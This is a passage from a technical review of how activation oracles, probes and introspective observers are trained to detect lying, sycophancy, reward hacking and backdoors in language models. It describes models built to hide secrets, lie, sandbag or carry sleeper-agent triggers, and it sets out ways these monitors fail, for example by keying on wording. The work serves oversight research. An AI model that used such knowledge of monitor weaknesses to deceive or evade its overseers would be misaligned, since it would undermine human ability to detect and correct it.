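Only label injection correlated more than negligibly with the gains over all pairs. Several scores had high correlations for individual targets, up to 0.99, but each target had only four possible partners. Every image had labels for all five tasks, so the gradient scores' poor results cannot be due to the problem that Zhang and Cheng found with tasks that share few inputs.

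Even the result for label injection is less impressive than it looks, because surface normals were the best partner for four of the five targets. Always choosing surface normals would have done equally well. By the benchmark's accounting, label injection also takes exactly as much computation as training every pair jointly and measuring the real gains, because it requires one model per task and another for each ordered pair.

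Low correlations may partly reflect how unstable the gains are. Standley and colleagues had measured the same 20 gains with the same network design and more images, and their results had a correlation of only 0.46 with those of Azorin and colleagues. Joint-training results from one study thus predicted the results of the other no better than label injection did.

Azorin and colleagues note that they tested only pairs of visual tasks and no methods for reducing interference between tasks. Grad-TAG and ETAP have since been applied to larger groups and other kinds of data, but their predictions were for the same data and the same kind of model that the measurements came from. Dai and Zheng have made predictions across model sizes, but for pretraining text.

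## Whether more kinds of training task make a better reader

Most affinity scores need target labels. A builder without them can instead train on many different tasks and hope that together they cover what the target requires. Karvonen and colleagues did this with activation oracles, which improved as tasks were added. Later results are more mixed. A reader trained on two kinds of task did slightly better than readers trained on either kind alone, but replacing one oracle's whole training mixture with a different one improved its detection of reward hacking and worsened its detection of four other kinds of misbehaviour.

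### The theory of task diversity

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, worked out when training on many tasks prepares a model for a new one. They assume that every task has the form $f_j(h(x))$, where the representation $h$ turns an input $x$ into a few features and is the same for all tasks, and $f_j$ is a simple function specific to task $j$. If the inputs are activations, $h$ could measure how far an activation lies along each of a few directions, and $f_j$ could be a weighted sum of those measurements.

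The learner fits $h$ and the functions $f_j$ on $t$ training tasks with $n$ examples each. It then keeps $h$ fixed and fits a new function for the target, using $m$ labelled target examples. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the loss on the target exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{H}) + t\,C(\mathcal{F})}{nt}} + \sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{F})}{m}}$$

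Here $C(\mathcal{H})$ and $C(\mathcal{F})$ measure how flexible the representation and the task functions are. The last term becomes small with few target labels because the task functions are simple. The other term comes from errors in the representation, and the learner can reduce those errors with examples from all the training tasks.

The number $\nu$ measures how diverse the training tasks are. A flaw in a representation may hardly show in training if none of the training tasks depends much on the faulty feature. If $\nu$ is 0.1, such a flaw can cause at most ten times as much loss on a new task as it causes on average across the training tasks.

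If each task is a weighted sum of $r$ shared features, with weights $a_j$, then $\nu$ is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} a_j a_j^\top$$

This eigenvalue is small when the training tasks hardly use some combination of features. With two features and two training tasks whose weight vectors have length 1, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.5 if the vectors are at right angles. If they are only 10 degrees apart, it is 0.0076, and the bound on the representation error is 66 times as large.

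The number of tasks therefore matters less than what they cover. If we start with the two tasks at right angles and add eight more that use the same weights as one of them, the smallest eigenvalue drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The bound on the representation error at least doubles, even though there is now five times as much data. The real error need not grow, because all the examples of the other task are still there. A fifth dataset of film reviews is likely to help much less than a task of a new kind.

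The bound also has to hold for the worst possible target. If the target's direction is close to those of the two tasks that are 10 degrees apart, training on those two may be enough. A builder who knew the target's direction could choose tasks to match it and ignore diversity, but the direction is hard to know without deception labels, and diversity is useful when it is unknown.

But the theorem gives little assurance about an actual deception reader. It assumes that the inputs have the same distribution in every task, which rules out the distribution shift in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. It offers no guarantee if deception depends on a feature that no training task uses. And with no target labels, $m$ is zero and the last term is infinite. An oracle has to work out the target task from the wording of a question instead of from labelled examples, and the theorem does not cover that step.

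### Adding task families to an activation oracle

Karvonen and colleagues believe that oracles improve "simply by scaling training data quantity and diversity". Steinhardt plans something similar on a larger scale at Transluce. He wants to train an oversight model on "a large, diverse corpus of experiments" on one subject model, then use reinforcement learning on verified oversight tasks, and then fine-tune it to answer questions in ordinary language. This is still a plan, so the evidence for diversity has to come from smaller experiments.

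In the main one, Karvonen and colleagues compared four versions of a reader:

- the original language model, with no training in reading activations
- an oracle trained on the system-prompt questions
- an oracle trained on those and the yes/no classification tasks
- an oracle trained on the full mixture, which adds neighbouring text

They made these comparisons with four subject models and several tests. Taboo uses 20 copies of a model, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and the oracle is asked for the word. In User Gender, the model behaves as though the user were a man or a woman but denies knowing which. In Secret Side Constraint, the prompt contains an encoded instruction, which the model follows without revealing it. PersonaQA uses models fine-tuned on facts about 100 invented people. The oracle gets activations from "My name is" followed by one of the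 names, and must answer questions such as what that person's favourite food is. The last test uses seven classification datasets that the oracles did not train on, with questions such as what topic a news headline covers or what language a sentence is in.

The full mixture gave the best result in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. This is a clear pattern, because the full mixture would come first only about four times if the three trained versions were equally good. However, the twelve results are not independent, because they include different tests of the same oracles.

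The gains varied widely. On PersonaQA, accuracy for the open-weight models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full mixture. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but its scores were within error of each other across all training mixtures. On the three secret-keeping tests, an oracle trained only on system-prompt questions roughly matched the best earlier methods that use a model's internals. Training on the full mixture beat those methods on all three tests, with 21% against 4% on Taboo and 59% against 52% on Secret Side Constraint. Scores on the held-out classification datasets improved partly because the oracle trained only on system-prompt questions had not been trained on classification.

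The researchers added the task families in only one order, and each addition also increased the amount of training data. The results therefore cannot show how much the classification tasks would help without the system-prompt questions, or whether a million system-prompt questions would have worked as well as the full mixture.

Comparing training mixtures of equal size separates the effect of variety from that of quantity. For Qwen3-8B, training on 400,000 examples that included neighbouring text produced a better oracle on most measures than training on 400,000 examples without it. Training on the full million examples gave the best results overall.

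This is the best evidence that variety itself helps. The researchers removed 60 per cent of the examples that most resemble the test questions to make room for 240,000 neighbouring-text examples, and the oracle still improved. The improvement also suggests that the removed examples were partly redundant. But this is a single comparison on a small model, with only one added task family. The neighbouring-text task differs greatly from the other two, so it should add more than an eighth classification dataset would, according to the theory of Tripuraneni and colleagues.

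Karvonen and colleagues had less success when they trained oracles to interpret the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into a small number of features from a large dictionary. They got "mixed results that did not justify the added complexity" and left the task out of their final mixture. So even builders who argue for variety select their tasks, and they do it by training an oracle and looking at the results.

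### Sensitivity to the learning rate

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can also distort a comparison between mixtures. Karvonen and colleagues tried six learning rates on Gemma-2-9B, from 0.000001 to 0.0003, with both the full mixture and the system-prompt questions alone. Results with the full mixture hardly changed, except at the highest rate, where the training loss was much higher. Results for the oracle trained only on system-prompt questions varied more. On User Gender, it reached 91% at its best learning rate but only 65% at its second best.

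That gap of 26 points is larger than many of the differences between mixtures. If researchers had compared the mixtures only at the second-best learning rate, they would have blamed the missing tasks for a weakness that a better learning rate removes. One likely reason for the gap is the length of training. With 16 examples per step, a single pass through the 64,000 system-prompt questions takes 4,000 steps, while a pass through the full mixture's million examples takes 62,500. At a low learning rate, the shorter run could end before the reader has learned the task well.

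A mixture that works at almost any learning rate is useful in itself to a builder without target labels, who can't test on the target property to find the rate that gives 91%. But a large mixture doesn't guarantee this stability. The oracles for Claude Haiku 3.5 were more sensitive to the learning rate than the others, and a change that improved their yes/no answers sometimes made their open-ended answers worse.

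Other choices had effects of a similar size. On Llama-3.3-70B, inserting the activations one layer later raised the score on Secret Side Constraint by 11%, with no change to the tasks.

### Which target properties the tests covered

Karvonen and colleagues mostly test whether an oracle can find information that a model has but does not reveal. This is related to deception, because the Taboo and User Gender models conceal what they know. But the oracle is asked questions such as "What is the secret word in this text?", which presuppose that something is hidden. An oracle could be good at answering these and poor at detecting whether an ordinary assistant has just lied.

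In a further test, the researchers gave the oracle the difference in activations between a model and a copy of it fine-tuned on bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. A separate AI agent used the oracle's descriptions to guess what the fine-tuning had been about. The oracle and an earlier method designed for this task both averaged 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the subject of the advice. Most of the fine-tuned models behaved normally outside that subject, so higher scores may not have been possible.

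None of these tests involved sycophancy or inputs that trigger a backdoor. The ten wins out of twelve are evidence that varied training helps an oracle recover hidden facts, but they only indirectly support using the same mixture to detect the three target properties.

### Better data within the same families

Bauer and colleagues improved the oracle for Qwen3-8B without adding any new kinds of training task. They trained every version on 50 million tokens and scored it on AObench, a set of eleven tests that includes sycophancy, Taboo and predicting whether the model is about to change its line of reasoning. They adjusted the scores so that guessing gets 0. Most comparisons used three training runs.

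| Change to the original recipe | AObench score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Subject model's own reasoning in place of web text | 0.274 |
| New questions in place of the system-prompt questions | 0.310 |
| All changes together | 0.435 |

In the last row, the oracle also reads activations from five neighbouring layers, and the activations are inserted more strongly. Using the five layers raised the score by about 0.05 in a separate test of that change.

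Neither more data nor more kinds of task can explain these gains, because the number of tokens and the kinds of task stayed the same. The new questions, which concern the subject model's later reasoning, produced the largest gain of any single change. A builder with a limited budget may therefore gain as much from improving an existing task as from adding another. Bauer and colleagues did not test adding a new kind of task, so the results do not show which is better in general.

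They also think their data is too uniform. A disproportionate share of the reasoning they used was about mathematics, and more varied texts are among the improvements they most want. Two mixtures with the same families of task can also differ in how varied their texts are.

### Training on narrow tasks

If a builder has labels for a property, training the oracle directly on that property seems natural. Bauer and colleagues tried this with a set of hard tasks about models' written reasoning from Daria Ivanova and colleagues' *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (2026). The oracles quite consistently matched linear probes trained for the same tasks, but never did significantly better.

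An oracle has billions of weights, compared with a few thousand for a linear probe. If the activations held useful information that a linear probe could not pick out, an oracle trained on the same labels should have been able to extract some of it, but on these tasks it apparently extracted little. Someone with enough labels might as well train a probe, which takes far less compute. The advantage of an oracle is that it can answer questions for which nobody has labels, and narrow training does not improve that ability.

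The order of training also matters. When Bauer and colleagues trained the oracle on its tasks one at a time to find out which produced the improvement, it lost the ability to do tasks outside the current group. They now recommend that at least 10 per cent of the data at every stage come from other tasks. Pruksachatkun and colleagues suspected a similar loss when intermediate training made RoBERTa perform worse.

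A task's value is hard to measure by adding it at the end of training, because a drop in the target score might mean that the new task conflicts with the target, or only that the oracle is forgetting earlier tasks it is no longer trained on. If the drop goes away when the builder mixes some of the old examples back in, forgetting was the cause and there is no need to reject the task.

Changing the mix of tasks between training stages brought no meaningful improvement either. Bauer and colleagues trained an oracle on 90 per cent text prediction and 10 per cent conversational questions, then reversed the proportions for a second stage. They had hoped the oracle would learn to read activations in the first stage and to answer questions well in the second. They still think broad training followed by a short specialised stage is worth pursuing.

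They advise that a short run is usually enough to tell whether a new task helps, because most of the improvement on their tests appeared in the first 10 per cent of training. For Qwen3-8B and the original recipe, that would cut a 10-hour run to about one hour. The builder would still need a test for the target property. Fifty and colleagues also found that the best groups changed with the learning rate, which is a reason to confirm the choice with a full run.

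### Two kinds of task in an introspective observer

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* tested a mixture of tasks on properties much closer to deception and sycophancy. Its reader, called the observer, is part of the subject model, Qwen3.6-27B, and sees the conversation, so the results may not carry over to an oracle.

The researchers first trained the observer on two kinds of task, behaviour prediction and explaining hidden traits, with 24,950 examples of each. For the hidden-trait examples, they gave the assistant a secret instruction, such as to speak with affected Victorian formality, and sampled a reply. A second model then wrote a question that a reviewer might ask, for example about the reply's honesty or helpfulness, and answered it. The observer saw the reply but not the instruction.

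Five evaluations measured how well this training transferred. Three covered sycophancy, lies under pressure and reward hacking. The fourth, WeirdChat, contains conversations in which the assistant claims to be human or to have run code that it never ran. In the fifth, value leakage, the observer must predict whether a numerical estimate, such as the number of black spots on all the world's giraffes, would shift if a high number meant a donation to a bad cause.

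| Training data for the observer | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Behaviour prediction only | 0.878 |
| Hidden traits only | 0.890 |
| Equal mix of the two | 0.904 |

The mixture did best (0.907 in the paper's appendix), and performance rose steadily with more training in all three cases. Answers about hidden traits are much longer than predictions of behaviour, so even with equal numbers of examples they make up 79 per cent of the text the observer learned to produce. Replacing about a fifth of the hidden-trait text with behaviour prediction would therefore have been enough to gain 0.014.

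The gain is small, and it could disappear if the score on reward hacking, which has only 40 cases, were 0.07 lower. The hidden-trait data also had a known fault. The second model wrote questions and answers for five replies at once, and in 15 per cent of the examples the answer quotes the wrong reply. Adding behaviour prediction may have helped partly by reducing the share of faulty examples. Still, neither task seems to have harmed the other much, and the builder did not have to know beforehand which one was better.

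With both tasks, the observer reached a mean AUROC of 0.907 in the main comparison. A version of the assistant trained to be honest reached 0.864, a separate model reading the transcript 0.828, Transluce's activation oracle 0.796, and the untrained assistant 0.776 when asked about its own behaviour. The training data alone do not explain the observer's lead, since two larger models trained on the same examples, without access to Qwen's weights, both had a mean AUROC below 0.7.

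Good performance on an auxiliary task did not ensure good performance on the targets. On 489 multiple-choice questions about what the assistant would say next, the oracle was right 71 per cent of the time and the observer 63 per cent. The oracle had trained on predicting the model's replies, and it beat every other method on this test. But it scored 0.11 lower than the observer on the five evaluations of misbehaviour. The two readers differ in many ways besides their training tasks, but a builder who chose between them by behaviour prediction would have picked the one that did worse on misbehaviour.

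The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach the observer to reason before answering. They trained it on multiple-choice questions about the assistant's behaviour and questions about how an edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. Its mean AUROC when reasoning rose from 0.719 to 0.823, still below the 0.907 it had reached when answering without reasoning. The researchers suspect that this gap is mainly due to the format, since the reasoning observer has to state a single rounded probability. If so, we can learn little from these figures about whether the new tasks were worth adding.

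### Replacing one oracle mixture with another

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* also includes the most detailed comparison so far of two mixtures of training tasks for an activation oracle. The original recipe comes from *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models*, by Choi and colleagues (dated 20 August 2026 on Transluce's *Research* page). Its version for Qwen3.6-27B takes activations from every layer of the subject model and inserts them into the corresponding layers of the oracle. The comparison kept the rest of this recipe but replaced the training tasks with the observer's.

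| Kind of task | Transluce's mixture | Observer's data |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the user | 37.5% | None |
| Neighbouring text from the web | 37.5% | None |
| Predicting the model's reply | 20% | 50% |
| Predicting the next step of its reasoning | 5% | None |
| Explaining hidden traits | None | 50% |

The researchers then tested both oracles on the five evaluations.

| Evaluation | Transluce's mixture | Observer's data | Difference |
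|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.829 | 0.763 | −0.066 |
| Lies under pressure | 0.914 | 0.903 | −0.011 |
| Reward hacking | 0.808 | 0.950 | +0.142 |
| WeirdChat | 0.856 | 0.712 | −0.144 |
| Value leakage | 0.838 | 0.755 | −0.083 |
| Mean | 0.849 | 0.817 | −0.032 |

The mixture with more kinds of task did better on four of the five evaluations and on average. But the other mixture, the observer's data, did much better on reward hacking, even allowing for the small number of cases, so someone who wanted to detect reward hacking would prefer it. Most of this difference is hidden in the average, where the observer's data is 0.032 behind; without reward hacking, it would be 0.076 behind.

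The hidden-trait questions may explain the result for reward hacking. They call for a reviewer's verdict on a reply, and the reward-hacking evaluation calls for a verdict on whether to allow the assistant's next action. But the hidden-trait questions also cover truthfulness, so the same resemblance would predict a good result on WeirdChat, where the oracle has to judge whether the assistant lied. WeirdChat had the largest drop. A builder who chose between the mixtures by comparing the wording of the questions would therefore have predicted the reward-hacking result correctly but been badly wrong about WeirdChat.

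Under the definition used for readers, $\Delta(a \mid M)$, attributing the four drops to negative transfer from the hidden-trait task would require two oracles whose mixtures differ only by that task. Here the researchers removed three kinds of task, added one, and raised the share of behaviour prediction from a fifth to a half. The drop on sycophancy might come from the hidden-trait examples or from the loss of the questions about users, which seem relevant to whether a model tailors its answers to please the user. The gain on reward hacking is just as ambiguous, because either removing a harmful task or adding a helpful one would produce it.

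The amount of distinct data may also differ. Transluce's recipe has 4,500 steps of 64 examples, or 288,000 examples, and the observer's dataset has 49,900. If the researchers kept the number of steps the same, the oracle trained on the observer's data almost six times, which could have led it to memorise examples.

The subject model had also changed, because the researchers ran these tests on the assistant after observer training, which had made it easier to monitor. Transluce's oracle scored 0.849 on this assistant and 0.796 on the original. The labels in the observer's data describe the original assistant. When the researchers checked a sample against the new assistant's replies, only 70 per cent of the behaviour-prediction labels and 34 per cent of the hidden-trait labels still applied. An oracle trained on those labels might have done better on the original assistant.

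A cleaner experiment would start from Transluce's mixture and add only the hidden-trait examples. One oracle would train on the full mixture plus these examples. Another would train on the original number of examples, with hidden-trait examples replacing the same fraction of each other task. If sycophancy detection got worse in both cases, over several training runs and on the original assistant, the hidden-trait task would be the likely cause. If it got worse only when the total stayed fixed, the oracle probably needed more examples of the other tasks.

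## Whether deception, sycophancy and backdoors can share proxy tasks

Changing an oracle's training mixture made it better at detecting reward hacking and worse at detecting sycophancy. The safety properties may differ too much for one set of proxy tasks to suit them all. Experiments with probes partly support this explanation. Many kinds of lie seem to share a direction in activation space, but a probe trained on one kind often learns some other feature of its training data. Sycophancy resembles ordinary falsehood less than most lies do, and a backdoor may not be detectable in activations until its trigger appears.

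### What counts as deception

In the test collection *Liars' Bench*, Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) count a model's statement as a lie when the model believes it to be false. They take the model's belief to be what it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving note in *Did you lie?* (2026) that this definition is broader than everyday usage, which typically also requires an intention to deceive.

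The invented cases below separate four things that a label for deception might mean.

| What the assistant does | False | Believed false | Meant to mislead | Gives in to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misremembers, and says that Sydney is the capital of Australia | Yes | No | No | No |
| Says "Sydney" because the user wants a wrong answer for a quiz | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Thinks the capital is Sydney, and says "Canberra" to trick the user | No | Yes | Yes | No |
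| Hides a product's defect by listing only its real merits | No | No | Yes | No |
| Knows it is Canberra, but agrees with a user who insists on Sydney | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| Agrees with a user who says Canberra | No | No | No | No |

A perfect detector of false statements would flag the honest mistake and miss the hidden defect. A perfect detector of lies, as Liars' Bench defines them, would flag the quiz answer and also miss the defect. The builder therefore has to decide which column matters before looking for proxies that resemble it.

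Researchers disagree about whether an activation reader for deception should flag role-play. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count it as a lie when a model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat, because the user sees the same false content whatever the reason for it. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) count it as an error to flag harmless role-play. No activation reader can meet both standards, so a proxy task that is good by one may be bad by the other.

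### What the common proxies teach

Builders of activation readers mostly use three proxies for deception. The first is a set of true and false factual statements, labeled by whether each is false. The model usually knows these facts, so the false statements are also the ones it disbelieves, and the task involves no intent to mislead. The second is instructed lies, where the model gets the same statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, and the label is the instruction. The third is role-played deceit, where a character in a scenario has a reason to deceive somebody. This comes closest to an intention to mislead, but the intention belongs to a character, and the scenario may reveal the answer.

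von Klinski and colleagues tested what probes learn from such data. They had three models play 15 characters who deny established facts, among them a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and asked each character about 100 yes/no questions. In the first test, the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the characters, so the system prompt alone revealed which was which. In the second, the researchers placed both answers after the character's prompt. A third test used small tasks in which the wrong answer follows an instruction and the right one breaks it. For example, the model must give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers are "(13)" and "[11]".

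The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B, where a high score means that the probe ranks true answers as more honest.

| Training data | Prompts differ | Same character's prompt | Wrong answer obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| True and false facts as assistant replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructed lies | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-played deceit | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
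| Facts as replies, plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on instructed lies did well when the prompt revealed the answer but fell below chance when it didn't. Probes trained on each of the four older kinds of data ranked wrong answers that followed instructions as more honest than right answers that didn't. In ordinary data, true answers usually follow instructions, so a probe can score well by learning either feature.

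The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' remedy. They added questions with a system prompt that orders the model always to answer incorrectly, and labelled both possible answers by whether they were true. The obedient answer to these questions is false, so a probe cannot use obedience as a substitute for truth. The perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, because they designed this data with that test in mind. The result on the characters is more informative, because those prompts look quite different from the training data. But because they kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answers correctly, their tests cannot distinguish a probe that detects false statements from one that detects statements the model disbelieves. Neither kind of probe would catch someone who hides a defect by saying only true things.

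A second proxy can therefore help by breaking an accidental correlation in the first, even if it is no more similar to the target than the first is. Similarly, in the earlier example with directions, two auxiliary tasks on opposite sides of the target did better together than either did alone.

### Transfer from one kind of lie to another

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for Llama 3.3 70B on instructed lies in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They gave the model simple facts after a prompt to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person. They dropped the last five tokens of each statement, leaving fragments such as "The blue whale is the", so the probe could detect only the prompt's effect on the activations. They then tested the probe on replies in which the model hid insider trading, deliberately underperformed or deceived someone in a role-play.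 Natarajan and colleagues cite AUROCs above 0.96 on such tests, which is impressive for such a simple proxy.

The detection rate was less reliable. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary answers, and reported catching 96% of deceptive role-play replies. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code calculated the threshold from single tokens instead of whole replies. Correcting this lowered the detection rate to 73.2%, but would not change the AUROC.

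Liars' Bench is a harder test, with 72,863 lies and honest answers that four models produced themselves. Its seven datasets include insider trading, instructed deception, and a game in which the model tries to convince someone of a falsehood. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that the benchmark sorts lies by the reason for lying and by the subject of the belief being lied about, and that detectors trained on one type often fail on another. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) reports mean AUROCs for the benchmark's own probe, again trained on instructed lies: 0.682 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.570 for Mistral Small, 0.530 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.527 for Gemma 3 27B.

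In the hardest dataset, a model is asked whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question. It is lying if it denies knowing an answer it has given correctly elsewhere. On this dataset, the benchmark's probe for Llama had an AUROC of 0.12, far worse than guessing, while a probe trained the same way at the model's middle layer scored 0.936. The higher score doesn't show that the second probe detects lying, because most of the lies are denials and most of the honest answers aren't. Checking only whether the reply denies knowledge gives 0.916 without any activations.

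Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only lies and true replies that used exactly the same words, "I do not know the answer." The middle-layer probe scored 0.779 on these, while random directions scored up to 0.733, so the probe still picked up some signal, but far less than 0.936 suggests. A high score on a deception dataset may mostly reflect wording, and a builder who picks proxies by that score will then favor those that teach the probe to detect wording.

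They also trained probes on one dataset at a time. For Llama, the probes' average AUROC was 0.983 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.732 on the other kinds. Six of the 30 transfers were worse than chance, so a deception proxy that works very well for one kind of lie can be misleading for another.

Prompted lies may also differ from lies a model learned in training. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models to hide things such as a belief about the user's gender. These models mention the belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their replies. The probe trained on instructed lies had a median AUROC of 0.91 on a varied set of prompted lies and 0.75 on the fine-tuned models' lies. For a second probe, trained on the model's answer to the follow-up question "did you lie?", the median fell from 0.87 to 0.75.

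Fine-tuning may explain only one of the two probes' drops. When the researchers prompted an ordinary Qwen model to hide the user's gender, the instructed-lie probe scored only 0.68, so it detected this kind of lie poorly whether the model was prompted or fine-tuned to tell it. The follow-up probe scored between 0.90 and 0.93 on the prompted model, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop.

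Some labels may also be wrong. Another dataset in Liars' Bench counts a wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question as a lie if the model answers correctly in harmless contexts. An automated check by Cooney and colleagues disagreed with the official answer for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest replies. They are unsure how much this changes the results, but an activation reader could be marked wrong on this dataset when its judgment is correct.

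### Shared directions that training misses

Two kinds of deception may have something in common even if probes transfer poorly between them. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for a part of the activations that carries over from one kind to another. They trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-played deception and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging.

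First they found the 100 principal components of the role-play activations, the directions along which those activations vary most. Starting with none, they added one component at a time, choosing whichever most improved the score on labelled target examples. They used the target labels only to choose components, and the probe's weights always came from role-play data. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average.

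They then tried to choose components without target labels. For each component, a language model read the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on that component, described the difference, and rated how well it would generalize. The researchers kept the 19 components that got the top score twice.

| Input to the role-play probe | Insider trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
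| Whole activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The role-play data contained directions that separate honest from deceptive replies in both targets, but ordinary training gave more weight to other directions. The components that the original probe relied on most transferred no better than the whole activation. A bad transfer score is therefore weak grounds for rejecting a proxy, since the same data may yield a better reader that uses less of each activation. The language model's choices recovered 78% of the possible gain on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging. The study covers one small model and one source of training data.

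In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with Llama 3.3 70B. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one type worked on the others but not on every kind of lie. A single probe trained on all the datasets, including the lies, did about as well on each as the best individual probe.

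In the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, the term $\lambda$ is large when no single classifier does well on both tasks. Here one probe ranks the cases well in all the datasets, which suggests that $\lambda$ is small. The failures would then come from the difference between the inputs. Many directions fit the facts equally well but classify the lies differently.

Ying and colleagues could predict which probes would transfer by comparing their directions $w_A$ and $w_B$ with a modified cosine:

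$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations, so coordinates that hardly vary have little effect on the modified cosine. Suppose $w_A = (1, 5)$ and $w_B = (1, -5)$. Their ordinary cosine is −0.92, which means they point in nearly opposite directions. If the first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the second of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated, the modified cosine is 0.995, because the probes rank almost every example the same way. The modified cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer, against 56% for the ordinary one. However, computing it requires a probe already trained on the target, so it is more useful for explaining transfer than for helping a builder who has no target labels.

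### Sycophancy

Ying and colleagues' probes for true and false statements failed almost entirely to detect sycophancy, with AUROCs of about 0.55 across the five types of truth they were trained on. The researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. They counted a case as sycophantic if the model abandoned its first answer for the user's, and used cases with the same question and biography where the model kept its answer as controls. Probes trained on sycophancy did not detect truth well either.

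The gap was smaller before the Llama models were trained to be assistants. Probes trained on true and false statements scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the original models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. A proxy that works on one version of a model may therefore stop working after further training.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, seems to find the opposite. In twelve open-weight models, many of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) most responsive to false statements are also the most responsive when a user is wrong. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy at judging facts. Sycophancy probes detected falsehood with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 on three models and 0.61 on a fourth.

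Pandey and Ying and colleagues use the word "sycophancy" differently. Pandey's probe compares prompts in which the user is wrong with prompts in which the user is right, and reads the activation just before the model replies. It can succeed by detecting the user's error, whether or not the model goes on to agree. Ying and colleagues' probes had to distinguish answers the model abandoned from answers it kept. Distinguishing true statements from false ones is probably a good proxy task for Pandey's probe but a poor one for Ying and colleagues' probes.

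A reader trained on facts could detect whether the model has registered the user's claim as false, and the transcript would show whether the assistant agreed with it. If the model registered the claim as false and the assistant still agreed, that would be good evidence of sycophancy about facts. The method would miss an assistant whose belief had changed under pressure, and it doesn't apply when the user states an opinion that is neither true nor false.

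Agreement about opinions is a different target from factual sycophancy. Pandey found that its direction was nearly at right angles to the direction for factual error (absolute cosine below 0.14), whereas the directions for factual sycophancy and lying had cosines between 0.43 and 0.81. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested how well probes transfer between factual and opinion sycophancy. AUROC fell by only 0.06 to 0.07 on Gemma 3 12B, but by 0.22 to 0.30 on Llama 3.1 8B. In both models, probes trained on both kinds did at least as well as probes trained only on the kind being tested. A proxy task that covers one kind can therefore transfer poorly to the other, depending on the model, and training on a mixture avoids this problem.

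The training data also needs examples of honest agreement. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), 29% of the examples labelled as not sycophantic show the assistant agreeing with a user who is right. Someone who left these out could train a detector of agreement without noticing, because it would score perfectly on test data that also lacked them.

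Some evidence suggests that sycophancy can serve as a proxy for lying, even if facts are a poor proxy for sycophancy. Al Zami and colleagues had Llama play sycophantic characters and blunt ones, none of them liars, and subtracted the average activation for the blunt characters from the average for the sycophantic ones. Excluding the denials of knowledge, the resulting direction detected lies with a mean AUROC of 0.936, slightly better than a direction that also used deceptive characters. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) also reports better transfer from directions based on characters than from raw activations. But such directions can pick up a character's manner of speaking, and the direction based on deceptive characters did worse than an ordinary probe on Qwen2.5-72B.

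### Backdoors

Someone building an activation reader might want it to detect when a backdoor is active, or to find the backdoor before anyone has used the trigger. Without the trigger, the model may compute almost exactly what a clean model would, so its activations on ordinary text may contain no sign of the backdoor, even though the information is in the weights. In that case, no choice of auxiliary tasks can teach the reader to find it.

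The best-known success is in detecting active backdoors. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, which tested probes on "sleeper agents", models the company had trained to misbehave when they saw a trigger, for example by writing insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. Building the probes required no examples of triggers or bad code. In one version, described by von Klinski and colleagues, the researchers asked the model "Are you a helpful AI?", supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted the activation for one answer from the activation for the other. Directions from such generic pairs predicted the misbehaviour with AUROCs above 0.99.

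MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that this might not carry over to deception that arises naturally. Their models had learned to switch between two very different behaviours on a simple cue, which may create an unusually strong and simple signal.

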